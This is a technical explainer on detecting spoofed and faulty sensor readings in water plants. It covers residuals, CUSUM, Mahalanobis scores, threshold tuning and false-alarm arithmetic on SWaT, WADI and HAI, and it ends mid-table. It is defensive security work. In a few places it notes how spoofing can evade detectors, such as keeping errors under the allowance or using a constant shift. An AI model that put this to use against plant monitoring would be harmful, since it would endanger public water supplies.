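The residual is large when the shift begins and again when it ends. In between it is zero, because the model adds the correct change to an earlier reading that is already shifted. A detector that checked every second would sound an alarm for thirty seconds and then stop, although every reading was still false. An operator who dismissed that alarm as a glitch would not get another until the spoofing ended.

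Ordinary sensor faults can cause the same problem. In *Criterions for Detectability and Strong Detectability of Faults in Linear Systems*, Nyberg calls a fault weakly detectable if a constant fault produces only a short pulse in the residual. Faults are often weakly detectable in systems that accumulate their inputs, as a tank accumulates water. The flows determine how fast the level changes, but not where it started.

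A second level sensor on the same tank solves the problem, since the two readings would differ by 200 mm for as long as the shift lasted. Without one, the detector can start from a level that someone has checked by hand and update it using only the metered flows. A constant shift then stays visible, but small errors in the flow meters accumulate. If the example tank's inlet meter reads 1% too high, the calculated level gains an extra 0.15 mm for every minute of filling, and the error passes the 5 mm tolerance after about 33 minutes.

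A compromise is to correct the running total by a fraction of each residual. If the detector corrects it by 10% of the residual every half-minute, the residuals after a 200 mm shift would be 200, 180, 162 mm and so on, and would stay above 5 mm for about 18 minutes. The detector could also switch to the running total only after an alarm, since an accumulated error of 9 mm per hour of filling matters little compared with a 200 mm shift.

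A false reading that keeps moving relative to the true water level produces prediction errors for longer. In one recorded attack on SWaT, the level reading for the stage-three tank fell by 1 mm a second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. This violated Nijsse and colleagues' five-second balance, since the reading dropped 5 mm in each interval when it should have risen.

Flow and pressure are easier to check than tank levels. They settle within seconds at values that depend mostly on which pumps are running and which valves are open, so a model can predict them from the equipment's state and neighbouring sensors, without the sensor's own past readings. If those inputs are genuine, the residual persists for as long as the false reading does. A tank's level also depends on its starting level, so the current state of the pumps and valves does not determine it.

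### Broken sensors, frozen readings and unusual operation

If the example tank's level sensor fails and its reading drops from 0.650 m to zero, the residual is −655 mm. A slower fault may produce almost no residual. If dirt makes the reading drift upwards by 12 mm an hour, the drift adds only 0.1 mm every half-minute, and a model that predicts from the latest reading produces residuals far too small to raise an alarm.

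A frozen reading falls between these cases. In the earlier example, the reading stuck at 0.600 m during a fill, and the tank overflowed fifty minutes later. From each frozen reading, the mass balance predicts a level of 0.605 m half a minute later, so the residual is always −5 mm. The rule requires *more* than 5 mm, so the alarm would never sound if the predictions had no noise. Small prediction errors would push some residuals over the limit, but predicting a full minute ahead works better because the residual is then −10 mm, clearly outside the tolerance. Adding up the residuals would also work, because they all have the same sign.

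Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas (2026), in *Systematic Integration of Digital Twins and Constrained LLMs*, catch frozen readings without a prediction. Their detector checks the last 30 seconds of data for several signals that barely vary at the same time. This works because a healthy sensor always jitters a little. The detector found a frozen stretch of 50 rows in SWaT data, with no false alarms in the normal operation they examined. But their main test covered only the first 1,400 of about 450,000 rows, and a rule that requires several flat signals could miss a single jammed float.

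Genuine readings can produce large residuals too. iTrust notes that one version of SWaT's normal recording begins with 30 minutes in which staff were emptying the raw-water tank for maintenance. The level fell although the data showed no water entering or leaving. A mass balance would raise alarms throughout, even though the level reading was correct, because no meter measured the outflow. iTrust later published a version without those 30 minutes.

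A broken sensor can also change how a plant runs. During a 100-hour attack-free run of the WADI testbed in December 2023, staff set the flow to one consumer tank to zero to avoid triggering the tank's faulty sensor, according to SUTD's *Water Distribution (WaDi)*. A model trained on earlier recordings could flag that zero reading as false, although the flow really had stopped.

Unusual conditions can also outlast an attack. Goh and colleagues describe a false level reading on the stage-one tank that lasted 12 minutes, after which the tank took nearly two hours to return to its usual cycle. The readings during the recovery were genuine, but they came from a state that might never have appeared in the model's training data.

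### Combining residuals from several sensors

A plant with 51 channels produces 51 residuals at each check, and comparing each with its own limit ignores how they move together. Suppose two flow meters sit on the same pipe. When the pump's output fluctuates, both readings deviate from their predictions in the same direction, so two moderate positive residuals are normal. A positive residual on one meter and a negative one on the other would be much more unusual, even if they were the same size.

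The Mahalanobis distance measures this. It first subtracts each sensor's average residual in normal operation, then allows for how widely each residual normally varies and how strongly the residuals are correlated. For two sensors, if *a* and *b* are the residuals measured in units of their normal spread and ρ is their correlation, the squared distance is

D² = (a² + b² − 2ρab) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.8, residuals of +2 and +2 give 4.4, while +2 and −2 give 40. Without the correlation term, both pairs would score 8. For any number of sensors, the formula is

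D² = (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

where *r* is the list of residuals, μ the list of their normal averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, a table of how much each residual varies and how each pair varies together. In normal operation D² averages the number of residuals, so a plant with 51 of them should score about 51.

Shi and colleagues used half this quantity as a common score for five detectors. On HAI, the testbed with a boiler, it detected 67% of attack moments, compared with 43% for the scoring rule that one of the neural networks normally uses. Both scores used the same residuals, with thresholds chosen afterwards to give a 1% false-positive rate.

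The score works only if μ and Σ still describe normal operation, and on SWaT they often did not. Shi and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of normal training moments scored above it. In the later recording, about 80% of normal moments scored above it with four of the five detectors, while with the fifth, GeCo, only 1.3% did. GeCo's formulas use at most three inputs each, which may make them less sensitive to changes elsewhere in the plant, although Shi and colleagues did not identify the cause of the shift.

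Re-estimating μ and Σ from recent data can correct for such changes, but it can also cause an attack to be treated as normal. Shi and colleagues updated the estimates every hour using a moving 12-hour window. On SWaT, the estimates came to include part of the ten-hour attack, and one neural network's chance of ranking a moment of attack above a normal one fell from 81% to 77%. Pausing the updates while alarms were frequent recovered most of the loss for that detector, but not for all the others. On WADI, updating greatly improved three of the five detectors.

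### What a residual can establish

A large residual means that a reading and a model disagree. The reading may be false, but the model may also be wrong about the current conditions, or one of its inputs may be false. Suppose the example tank's inflow meter sticks at zero during a fill. The model then predicts that the level will fall by 2.5 mm in the next half-minute, while the true reading rises by 5 mm. The resulting residual of +7.5 mm raises an alarm for the level sensor, although that sensor is working correctly.

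Further comparisons can narrow down the cause. *HydroJEV* (2026), a system for water-distribution networks, runs ten consistency checks on each event. Some compare the readings with a simulation of the network. Two others test whether the reported pump and valve states match the control rules, one using the reported tank levels and the other the simulated levels. The table applies the same idea to the example tank, but uses a running total of the metered flows instead of the simulation.

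| What is wrong | Level reading against running total | Inlet valve against level reading | Inlet valve against running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet valve jammed open, water at 0.95 m | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| False level reading of 0.60 m, water at 0.95 m | Disagree | Agree | Disagree |
| Inflow meter stuck at zero during a fill, water at 0.65 m | Disagree | Agree | Agree |

In the second case, an open inlet valve is correct for a tank at 0.60 m but wrong for one at 0.95 m, which suggests that the controller is acting on a false level. In the third case, the running total has fallen to about 0.43 m, and an open inlet valve is correct for both that level and the true one.

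The second row is the same for a jammed float and a spoofed reading. *HydroJEV* looks for several reported values that agree with one another but conflict with physical measurements elsewhere in the network, a pattern that a single faulty instrument cannot explain. With a leak or a jammed valve, the readings depart from the simulation, but independent meters still agree with one another. This method helps identify spoofing only when someone has falsified several readings to make them consistent.

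*Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs* (2026) argues that detecting an anomaly and finding its cause require inherently different techniques. It studies software that manages distributed energy sources. Its method combines physical measurements with a trace of how data moved through the program, and looks for a path from a stored measurement to a control setting.

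## Alarm thresholds, with and without memory of past errors

A fixed tolerance is applied to each check separately, without regard to past residuals. The example tank's frozen reading left a residual of −5 mm at every check, which never exceeded the 5 mm limit. One such residual means little, but twenty in a row with the same sign would be very unusual for a working sensor.

Engineers call the single-residual rule stateless, because it keeps nothing from one check to the next. A stateful rule carries a running score forward. The score can be an average over a recent window, for example, or a weighted average that favours the latest residuals. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019) mention both in *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* but use the cumulative sum, CUSUM, in their own simulation of two connected tanks. CUSUM starts at zero. At each check it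 adds the size of the residual, subtracts a fixed allowance, and replaces a negative result with zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + size of residual − allowance)

A detector with memory keeps a running sum of prediction errors, subtracting an allowance from the size of each error before adding it. The allowance is the amount of error that normal operation can explain, so ordinary jitter lowers the sum, which builds up only when errors stay larger than usual. An alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a threshold, and the sum then restarts from zero.

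### Ten checks by hand

Suppose the float of the tank's level sensor starts to stick just before the fourth check. The water rises 5 mm every half-minute but the reading rises only about 1 mm, so the residuals stay near −4 mm. The stateless rule has its usual limit of 5 mm, and CUSUM has an allowance of 2 mm and a threshold of 10 mm.

| Check | Residual (mm) | Size minus allowance (mm) | Sum (mm) | Stateless rule | CUSUM |
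|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | −1.2 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | −2.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| 3 | +1.1 | −0.9 | 0 | – | – |
| 4 | −4.1 | +2.1 | 2.1 | – | – |
| 5 | −3.6 | +1.6 | 3.7 | – | – |
| 6 | −4.4 | +2.4 | 6.1 | – | – |
| 7 | −3.9 | +1.9 | 8.0 | – | – |
| 8 | −4.3 | +2.3 | 10.3 | – | Alarm |
| 9 | −3.7 | +1.7 | 1.7 | – | – |
| 10 | −4.0 | +2.0 | 3.7 | – | – |

The stateless rule never raises an alarm, because no residual exceeds 5 mm. CUSUM raises an alarm on the fifth bad residual, then resets to zero. It would raise another about five checks later if the float were still sticking.

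The sum also handles brief, normal errors better. When the inlet valve closes at the high mark, a model that assumed it would stay open overpredicts the inflow, and the residual can reach 7.5 mm. If the valve closes within ten seconds of the prediction, the error exceeds 5 mm and the stateless rule raises a false alarm, which would happen at about one closure in three. The sum rises by at most 5.5 mm at each closure and then falls back.

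### How long the sum takes to raise an alarm

If every residual has the same size, each check adds the same amount to the sum, namely the error minus the allowance. The number of checks before the alarm is therefore

detection delay = threshold ÷ (error − allowance)

In the frozen-reading example, the error is 0.005 m per check. With an allowance of 0.002 m and a threshold of 0.03 m, the sum grows by 0.003 m per check. It equals the threshold at the tenth check, after five minutes, and exceeds it at the eleventh. At the tenth check, the water has risen 5 cm, and 45 minutes remain before it reaches the rim.

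The next table gives the approximate delay in checks for other errors and thresholds, all with an allowance of 2 mm.

| Steady error per check | Threshold 15 mm | Threshold 30 mm | Threshold 60 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm or less | Never | Never | Never |
| 3 mm | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| 5 mm | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 8 mm | 3 | 5 | 10 |

Doubling the threshold doubles the delay. An error no larger than the allowance never raises an alarm, however long it lasts, because it adds nothing to the sum. CUSUM therefore misses the slow drift of 12 mm an hour, just as the stateless rule does. An attacker who knows the allowance could also keep a false reading's errors below it, which a later section covers.

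CUSUM is slower than the stateless rule on medium-sized errors. A steady 8 mm error exceeds the stateless rule's 5 mm limit at the first check, while the CUSUM sum takes five checks to reach 30 mm. Both rules raise an alarm immediately when a single residual exceeds 32 mm. Running both takes very little computing, but each rule contributes its own false alarms.

CUSUM keeps a running sum of past residuals but no record of the true water level. The previous section's constant 200 mm shift produces only one large residual until it ends, so CUSUM alarms once and restarts from zero. Without the restart, the sum would be 198 mm and would take at least 84 normal checks, or 42 minutes, to fall back to the threshold. The alarm would stay on longer, but it would also do so after a single glitch. A common compromise is to cap the sum a little above the threshold.

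### Choosing the allowance

*Statistical Process Control*, a lecture course by Bourazas (2026), follows the textbook rule of setting the allowance to half the error that the chart should catch. Among all charts with the same average time between false alarms, that choice gives the shortest average delay for an error of that size. A smaller allowance detects small errors better but reacts more slowly to large ones, since it needs a higher threshold to keep false alarms equally rare. By this rule, the 2 mm allowance suits a steady error of 4 mm.

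The textbook rule applies to a version of CUSUM that keeps separate sums for errors above and below the prediction, so positive and negative jitter cancel out within each sum. Adding absolute errors prevents this cancellation, so the allowance must at least exceed the average absolute residual in normal operation. If that average is 0.8 mm and the allowance is 0.6 mm, the sum gains 0.2 mm per check and reaches the 30 mm threshold after 150 checks. A healthy sensor would then raise a false alarm about every 75 minutes.

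In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) feed CUSUM the squared Mahalanobis distance from the previous section. In normal operation, this distance averages to the number of sensors. They prove that the sum does not keep growing if the allowance exceeds that number. With a smaller allowance, the sum eventually crosses any threshold.

### Setting the threshold from normal data

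The threshold almost always comes from a recording of normal operation. The oldest method takes the average score and adds a fixed number of standard deviations, usually three. *FourStat* (2026) traces this method to Shewhart's work of 1930. For bell-shaped errors, about 0.27% fall outside three standard deviations on either side, so a sensor checked every half-minute, or 2,880 times a day, would raise about eight false alarms daily. Plant errors usually have more extreme values than a bell curve, for instance when valves switch, which would make the real number higher.

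Setting the threshold at a percentile of past normal residuals avoids assuming a shape for their distribution. At the 99.9th percentile, one normal check in a thousand should exceed the threshold. But a single day's recording contains only about three residuals above that level, so the estimate rests on very few points. A threshold set just above the largest normal score depends on only one point. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) set its threshold this way in a simulated plant, which guaranteed zero false alarms in the attack-free runs but not in later operation.

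In that simulation CUSUM detected the attack much later, and by a smaller margin, than PASAD, a detector that looks for changes in the pattern of a sensor's readings. This may be partly because the allowance was 0.3 times the standard deviation of the readings rather than of the residuals. For the example tank, whose level swings between 0.5 and 0.8 m, that formula would give an allowance of about 26 mm and hide every steady error in the delay table, the largest of which is 8 mm.

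#### Tuning for a chosen false-alarm rate

For the stateless rule, the threshold follows from the distribution of errors during normal operation. If they are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 1 mm, one false alarm per thousand checks requires a threshold of 3.3 mm. The CUSUM threshold is harder to calculate because each value of the sum depends on the one before. Murguia and Ruths divide the range from zero to the threshold into many narrow bands and calculate the probability of moving from each band to every other at the next check. From these probabilities they compute the average number of checks before the sum crosses the threshold. The false-alarm rate is one divided by that average, and they adjust the threshold to get the rate they want.

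To illustrate the method with only a few bands, suppose the sum can be 0, 1 or 2, with an alarm at 3. Each normal check raises the sum by one with probability 0.1 and otherwise lowers it by one, unless it is already at zero. Getting from 0 to 1 takes ten checks on average. Getting from 1 to 2 takes 100, because the sum usually falls back first, and getting from 2 to 3 takes 910. The average time to a false alarm is therefore 1,020 checks, or eight and a half hours at one check per half-minute. Raising the alarm level from 3 to 4 adds another 8,200 checks, which makes the average more than three days, but it delays the detection of a steady error by only one check if that error raises the sum by one each time.

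The textbook calculation in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an average of 465 checks between false alarms, with an allowance of half a standard deviation and a threshold of five standard deviations. On average, one sensor checked every half-minute would raise a false alarm in less than four hours, so a plant with 51 channels would need a much higher threshold.

All these calculations assume that normal errors are independent of one another, and the method of Murguia and Ruths also assumes a linear plant with Gaussian noise. In real plants, consecutive errors often have the same sign. If the tank's detector checks every second instead of every half-minute, still predicting 30 seconds ahead, then when the inlet closes, nearly thirty predictions made while it was open have yet to be compared with readings, and all of them are too high. Their errors raise the sum by about 58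 mm, enough to exceed the 30 mm threshold at every ordinary closure, so a threshold tuned for one checking interval can't be reused for another.

Many engineers tune alarm settings by trial. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), which studies a water distribution network, cites a theoretical method but adjusts the allowance and threshold on historical data until the false-alarm rate is acceptable. Tuning this way accounts for any runs of errors in the data, but it needs a long recording, because a rate of one false alarm a month is hard to measure in a week of data.

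#### Fitting the extreme values

Extreme-value methods estimate how often errors larger than any in the recording should occur. The usual one, peaks over threshold, begins with a provisional limit that a small share of normal scores exceed. It then fits a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to the amounts by which they exceed it. As *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) explains, a theorem shows that this curve fits the excesses over a high limit for almost any original distribution. If *u* is the provisional limit, *p* the share of scores above it and *q* the share that should exceed the final threshold, then

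threshold = u + (σ ÷ ξ) × [(p ÷ q)^ξ − 1]

Here σ sets the scale of the excesses, and ξ sets how heavy the tail is, meaning how common very large errors are. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes u + σ × ln(p ÷ q).

Suppose 2% of the tank's normal residuals exceed 2 mm, by 0.4 mm on average, and the operator wants a false alarm on only one check in ten thousand. The threshold is 4.1 mm if the tail's shape parameter ξ is zero, and 5.0 mm if ξ is 0.2 and the average excess is the same. Estimating ξ well takes plenty of data. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) also fits the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 of them, which means 1,500 scores, or twelve and a half hours of half-minute checks.

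The method still assumes that the future tail resembles the past one. A yearly maintenance job that drains a tank is missing from a month's recording, and a curve fitted to valve jitter won't predict it. Runs of errors are also a problem, since thirty large residuals from one valve closure carry about as much information as a single residual. *FourStat* also describes taking only the largest score from each fixed block of time, which reduces this problem but leaves fewer scores to fit.

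#### Requiring several alarms in a row

An operator can also ignore an alarm until the next two checks agree with it. If 1% of normal checks exceed the threshold and the errors are independent, three in a row should happen about once in a million sequences, but real alarms come two checks later. This calculation also fails when errors come in runs. The rule can miss real spoofing too. With one check per half-minute, the constant 200 mm shift produces one large residual when it starts and another when it ends, so a detector that needs even two in a row would miss both.

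#### When normal operation changes

A threshold set on earlier data can fail on later data even if the method for setting it was sound. This happened for four of the five detectors that Shi and colleagues studied on SWaT. A mismatch between the two can also be small enough to go unnoticed. On HAI, they set thresholds to flag 0.5% of normal moments. The Mahalanobis score flagged 2.19% of later normal moments and caught 72% of attack moments. The neural network's usual score flagged 0.51% of later normal moments but caught only 38% of attack moments.

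One remedy is to recalculate the threshold from recent data. Shi and colleagues tried this on SWaT, using the 99th percentile of the preceding 12 hours. For the four failing detectors, the share of normal moments flagged fell from about 80% to between 2% and 10%. One still caught 71% of attack moments, but the other three caught between 1% and 20%. GeCo, which had worked with a fixed threshold, went from catching 69% of attack moments to 16%. SWaT's ten-hour attack accounts for about 70% of the attack moments in this comparison, and after its first few hours, errors from the attack itself determined the threshold.

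Updating the threshold more slowly limits the damage. The spacecraft method allows the threshold to change by at most 5% per window, but it could still double within fifteen windows. *Segmented Confidence Sequences and Multi-Scale Adaptive Confidence Segments for Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that window length is often hard to tune. For a water plant, it is probably safer to keep the threshold fixed and recalculate it only after an engineer approves each new period of normal data.

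### A live test on SWaT

Most results on thresholds come from recorded data, but Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues (2024) connected a CUSUM detector to the working SWaT plant and ran it for ten hours over several sessions while a script attacked the plant. Their paper, *Time Constant*, applies CUSUM to the response times of pumps and valves rather than to prediction errors. When a valve opens, the flow takes a characteristic time to build up. The detector measures the time from the valve's change of state until the linked sensor is 90% of the way to its full value, and compares it with the average for that valve.

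Each pump or valve had four running sums, for switch-on and switch-off times that were too long or too short. The allowance was half a standard deviation. Ahmed and colleagues searched for thresholds that kept false alarms to at most 2% in each direction on recorded data. For the inlet valve of the stage-one tank, the average opening time was 17.79 seconds, the allowance 1.12 and the threshold for slow openings 6.56. A single opening longer than about 25.5 seconds would raise an alarm. If every opening took 21 seconds, the alarm would come on the fourth. The delay depends on how often the valve moves, so it could be hours for a slow tank.

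The detector also raised alarms when a pump or valve switched again before completing its last change, or took too long to complete one. The table gives the detection rates for CUSUM alone and for all the alarms together.

| Attack | Number | CUSUM alone (%) | All alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow readings held constant | 29 | 14 | 17 |
| One false command to a pump or valve | 116 | 52 | 53 |
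| Pump or valve switched on and off repeatedly | 105 | 96 | 100 |
| Readings replaced by a smooth curve during switching | 53 | 83 | 83 |
| Reading frozen during switching | 62 | 95 | 97 |
| Equipment status and reading both falsified | 117 | 55 | 89 |
| Readings of two sensors swapped | 39 | 28 | 31 |

The detector did well when an attack disturbed the timing of a switch. It did poorly on constant and swapped readings, as Ahmed and colleagues expected, because those attacks involve no switch whose timing it can check. Some of the false commands matched what the equipment was already doing, which also left nothing to detect. A predictive model can catch a constant false flow (see the previous section), so the two methods could complement each other.

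Ahmed and colleagues do not report the number of false alarms during the live run. With 521 attacks in ten hours, one began about every 69 seconds on average, so the run probably contained too little normal operation to measure the false alarm rate. Some apparent successes on constant readings may have been false alarms that coincided with an attack. There appears to be no later published test of CUSUM on a live water plant, and this one does not establish how a sum of prediction errors would perform there.

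## False alarms and how to count them

There are three common ways to count false alarms, and a detector can do well on one and badly on another. The first is the false-positive rate, which is the share of checks during normal operation that raise an alarm. The second is the share of all alarms that are false. The third is the average length of normal operation between false alarms.

Suppose the example tank's detector checks the level every 30 seconds for a day, and someone spoofs the reading for one hour. The detector flags 28 of the 2,760 checks on normal operation and 108 of the 120 checks during the spoofing. The false-positive rate is 28 ÷ 2,760, or about 1%. Of the 136 alarms, 28 are false, or 21%. False alarms occur about every 49 minutes of normal operation, on average. The next day nobody spoofs the reading, and the detector flags 29 of its 2,880 checks. The false-positive rate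 and the time between false alarms hardly change, but the share of alarms that are false rises to 100%.

### From a rate to a workload

A false-positive rate means little without the checking interval. At a rate of 5%, a detector that checks one sensor every second raises 180 false alarms an hour, while one that checks every 30 seconds raises six. The table gives the number of false alarms a day for a single sensor.

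| False-positive rate | One check a second | One check every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,320 | 144 |
| 1% | 864 | 29 |
| 0.1% | 86 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 0.3 |

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, used this arithmetic to set a limit of 0.1% before seeing any results, because a control room might accept three false alarms a day. Detectors with the same false alarm rate can still raise different numbers of false alarms if some produce scores less often. One neural network in the comparison produced only about one score for every 20 readings, so at 0.1% it would raise about one false alarm a week.

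A limit on false alarms may also allow good detection in a simulator but much less in a real plant. Blakely applied the same kinds of disturbance to recordings from a simulated chemical process and from a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. With the false-positive rate held at 0.1%, the better of two neural networks flagged at least 89% of the disturbed readings for two of the seven disturbances in the simulator. On the real loop, it flagged at most 12% for any disturbance. Because the comparison covers only one simulator and one real system, it cannot show how much of the gap comes from simulation itself, and neither system treats water.

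All these figures count flagged checks, but false alarms tend to come in runs. A detector that checks every second with a 5% false-alarm rate might flag one continuous stretch of 72 minutes a day, perhaps while staff drain a tank, or one isolated second in every twenty. The first interrupts the operator once a day and the second 4,320 times. The time between false alarms differs between the two cases only if each run counts as one alarm.

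### Many sensors

If a plant tests each of its 51 channels separately, every check has 51 chances of a false alarm. If each channel has a 1% false-positive rate and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵¹, or 40%. At 5% per channel, the chance is 93%.

The simplest fix, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the rate wanted for the whole plant by the number of channels. To keep the plant at 1%, each channel gets 0.02%. The plant's rate then cannot exceed 1%, however the errors are related. But when sensors move together, their false alarms coincide, so the true rate ends up well below 1% and the detector is less sensitive than necessary. *A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) found that, in 100 simulations of a water-distribution network, separate limits gave a network-wide rate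 considerably above the intended 5% and the Bonferroni correction gave one substantially below it.

The alternative is to combine the sensors into one score and set one threshold on it. That paper uses Hotelling's T², which is the squared Mahalanobis distance. An alarm on the combined score does not identify the sensor responsible, so an operator still needs the individual residuals to know where to look.

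### When attacks are rare

The share of alarms that are false depends on how often attacks happen, which engineers call the base rate. If *f* is the false-positive rate, *d* the share of attack checks that the detector flags, and *a* the share of all checks that fall during an attack, then

share of alarms that are false = *f* (1 − *a*) ÷ [*f* (1 − *a*) + *d* *a*]

*Ti-iLSTM* (2026), a small neural network tested on SWaT data, flagged 342 of 16,496 normal sequences and 13,387 of 13,495 anomalous ones. This gives a false-positive rate of 2.1% and a detection rate of 99.2%. Only 2.5% of its alarms were false, but 45% of the test sequences were anomalous, and no working plant is under attack nearly half the time. Here is the same detector with rarer attacks:

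| Share of checks during an attack | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|
| 45% (the test) | 2.5% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% |

The third row corresponds to almost nine hours of spoofing a year, probably far more than most plants will ever experience. At that rate, catching every attack check instead of 99.2% would still leave 95% of the alarms false. Reducing that share to 5% would require a false-positive rate of about one in 19,000 normal checks.

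In a plant that nobody attacks, every spoofing alarm is false, however good the detector is. The share of alarms that are false is therefore a poor target for a working plant. A more useful test is whether staff have time to investigate every alarm, which depends on how often alarms come and how long each one takes to check.

The number of false alarms also depends on how the data are labeled. *SRLR* (2025), a method that recovers a plant's control rules from its records, had a false-positive rate of 0.68%. Some of its false alarms came after an attack had ended, while the water level was still returning to normal. Another, which an operator would have wanted, came as soon as a pump switched on when it should not have. It counted as false because the data were labeled normal until the pipe burst.

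### Two limits of 5%

Chen and colleagues used two 5% limits in the same paper that would mean very different things in a control room. In their test on shifted readings, they considered a detector impractical if its false-positive rate, the share of normal cases it flagged, was above 5%. In their test of early warnings, they considered a system unreliable if more than 5% of its warnings were false.

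A detector that only just meets the first limit could raise 180 false alarms an hour on each sensor at one check a second, or 1,440 an hour across the eight sensors in Chen and colleagues' test. Even at one check every 30 seconds, the eight sensors could raise 48 an hour, or one every 75 seconds, and no operator could investigate them all. Chen and colleagues report only whether each detector passed, so a passing detector's false-alarm rate could be 4.9% or 0.01%. We therefore don't know how many false alarms came with the boosted trees' good detection rates on the tanks.

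Under the second limit, at least 19 of every 20 warnings are real, so an operator who receives one should act on it immediately. But this holds only if attacks are as common as they were in the test, where Chen and colleagues attacked the plant ten times for each sensor. Suppose each of the ten attacks on a tank produces one warning, and the system gives one false warning during ten hours of normal operation. One warning in eleven, or 9%, is false, so the system fails the second limit. With a check every 30 seconds, its false-positive rate is one in 1,200, or 0.08%, which easily meets the first limit. A system with a 4% false-positive rate would also meet the first limit, but it would give 48 false warnings alongside the ten real ones.

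The result changes again if every flagged prediction counts as a warning. If each attack sets off warnings for ten minutes, the ten attacks produce 200 warnings, and the system can give ten false warnings and still pass. Ten false warnings are 0.8% of the normal checks, so the second limit is still about six times stricter than the first. The ratio depends on how long the plant ran normally during the test, which Chen and colleagues do not state.

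In service, the system that gives one false warning every ten hours would give 876 false warnings a year. If one real attack occurred that year, more than 99% of the system's warnings would be false, although the system itself had not changed.

### When normal operation changes

These calculations assume that a false-positive rate measured in testing still holds later. When Shi and colleagues ran five detectors on SWaT, four of them flagged about 80% of later normal moments instead of the intended 1%. One of the four, a neural network called GDN, also flagged 93% of the attack moments, which would look like excellent detection if the false-positive rate were left out.

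Re-fitting the reference (re-estimating the normal averages and covariances, as described earlier) helped only in some cases. Shi and colleagues measured the effect with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack moment scores higher than a randomly chosen normal moment. For example, if two attack moments score 4 and 9 and three normal moments score 1, 2 and 5, the attack moment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, so it can be fairly high even when the alarms are useless. GDN's AUC on SWaT was 0.81 with the same reference that made it flag 80% of normal moments.

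The mean AUC across the fifteen combinations of the five detectors with the SWaT, WADI and HAI datasets was 0.751 with the original references. Re-fitting all the references every hour raised it only to 0.759, because losses in some combinations nearly cancelled the gains in others. Re-fitting only where a simple test indicated it raised the mean to 0.809.

The test needs no record of when attacks happened. It divides the median of the hourly median scores by the score expected if the reference still described normal operation. Shi and colleagues kept the reference if the ratio was below 3 and refitted it if the ratio was above 10. On SWaT the ratio was 0.18 for GeCo, the one detector whose threshold had held, and about 8,700 for GDN.

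The test indicated re-fitting in seven combinations. Re-fitting raised the AUC in four of them, three of which were on WADI, where the gains were 0.20 to 0.34. It lowered the AUC by 0.002 to 0.037 in the other three, all on SWaT. Re-fitting would have lowered the AUC in all eight combinations where the test indicated keeping the reference. GeCo's AUC on SWaT would have dropped from 0.89 to 0.52, which is little better than guessing.

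Much of the trouble on SWaT came from its ten-hour attack, because some of its readings entered the re-fitted references. Pausing re-fits when more than 20% of the previous hour had raised alarms helped some detectors far more than others. FuSAGNet, a neural network, had an AUC of 0.85 with no re-fitting, 0.71 with re-fitting and no pauses, and 0.92 with pauses. TranAD, another neural network, had an AUC of 0.39 with or without pauses, which is worse than guessing. A pause lasts at most 24 hours, so a false reading that lasted longer could still enter the reference.

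These results probably overstate how well the selective approach works, because the test used the whole recording, which an operator would not have had while the plant was running. The cut-offs of 3 and 10 came from one detector's results. They worked for the other detectors on the same testbeds but not on recordings from a distillation plant that runs in short batches, where only 5 of the 17 recommended re-fits helped.

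#### Better prediction with more false alarms

Re-fitting the reference also explains why the 27.3% cut in GDN's prediction error, described earlier, did not guarantee better detection. Shi and colleagues measured the effect on HAI with average precision, which averages the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold is lowered to catch more attack moments. The original model scored 0.573. The more accurate model scored 0.452 with a reference fitted to its own residuals and 0.593 with the original model's reference.

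A likely explanation is that a more accurate model leaves smaller residuals on the data used for fitting, so new errors are compared with a narrower normal spread. Suppose residuals for the example tank normally spread by 1 mm with one model and 0.7 mm with a better one. If a change in pumping adds an error of 3 mm to both, the error is 3 times the normal spread for the first model and 4.3 times for the second. The squared score about doubles, so the better model raises more false alarms. Shi and colleagues found that normal scores rose sharply in two of the five HAI recordings after re-fitting, which fits this explanation, but their experiment did not isolate the cause.

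Average precision also depends on the base rate, while AUC does not. On WADI, GeCo had an AUC of 0.675, clearly better than guessing, but its average precision was 0.099 in a recording where attacks took up 6.7% of the time. Averaged over thresholds, roughly nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

### Evidence from working utilities

Some water utilities have run automatic detectors for years, but the best-documented systems look for contamination, not spoofed readings. Their software flags unusual changes in properties such as chlorine, acidity and conductivity, measured by sensors in the pipe network. One such program, CANARY, from the EPA and Sandia National Laboratories, includes a method that uses linear prediction from recent readings. Electronics Cooling's *Software protects water utilities from terrorist attacks and contaminants* (2011) explains that CANARY compares its predictions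 with current readings using the last day and a half to two days of data, and that a single outlier does not trigger an alarm. CANARY's false-alarm record is relevant to spoofing because spoofing detectors based on predictive models also raise alarms when readings differ from predictions.

#### The EPA's comparison of five systems

EPA's *Water Quality Event Detection System Challenge* (2013) tested CANARY and four other systems on recordings from six monitoring stations at four American utilities. Developers tuned their software on three months of data from each station and could not adjust it afterwards. The remaining data covered 1,568 days in total. The EPA added 96 simulated contaminations to each station's record and also found 13 real anomalies in the data. It counted a run of flagged checks as one alert and merged alerts less than 30 minutes apart. These are CANARY's results:

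| Station | False alerts a day | Events detected | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
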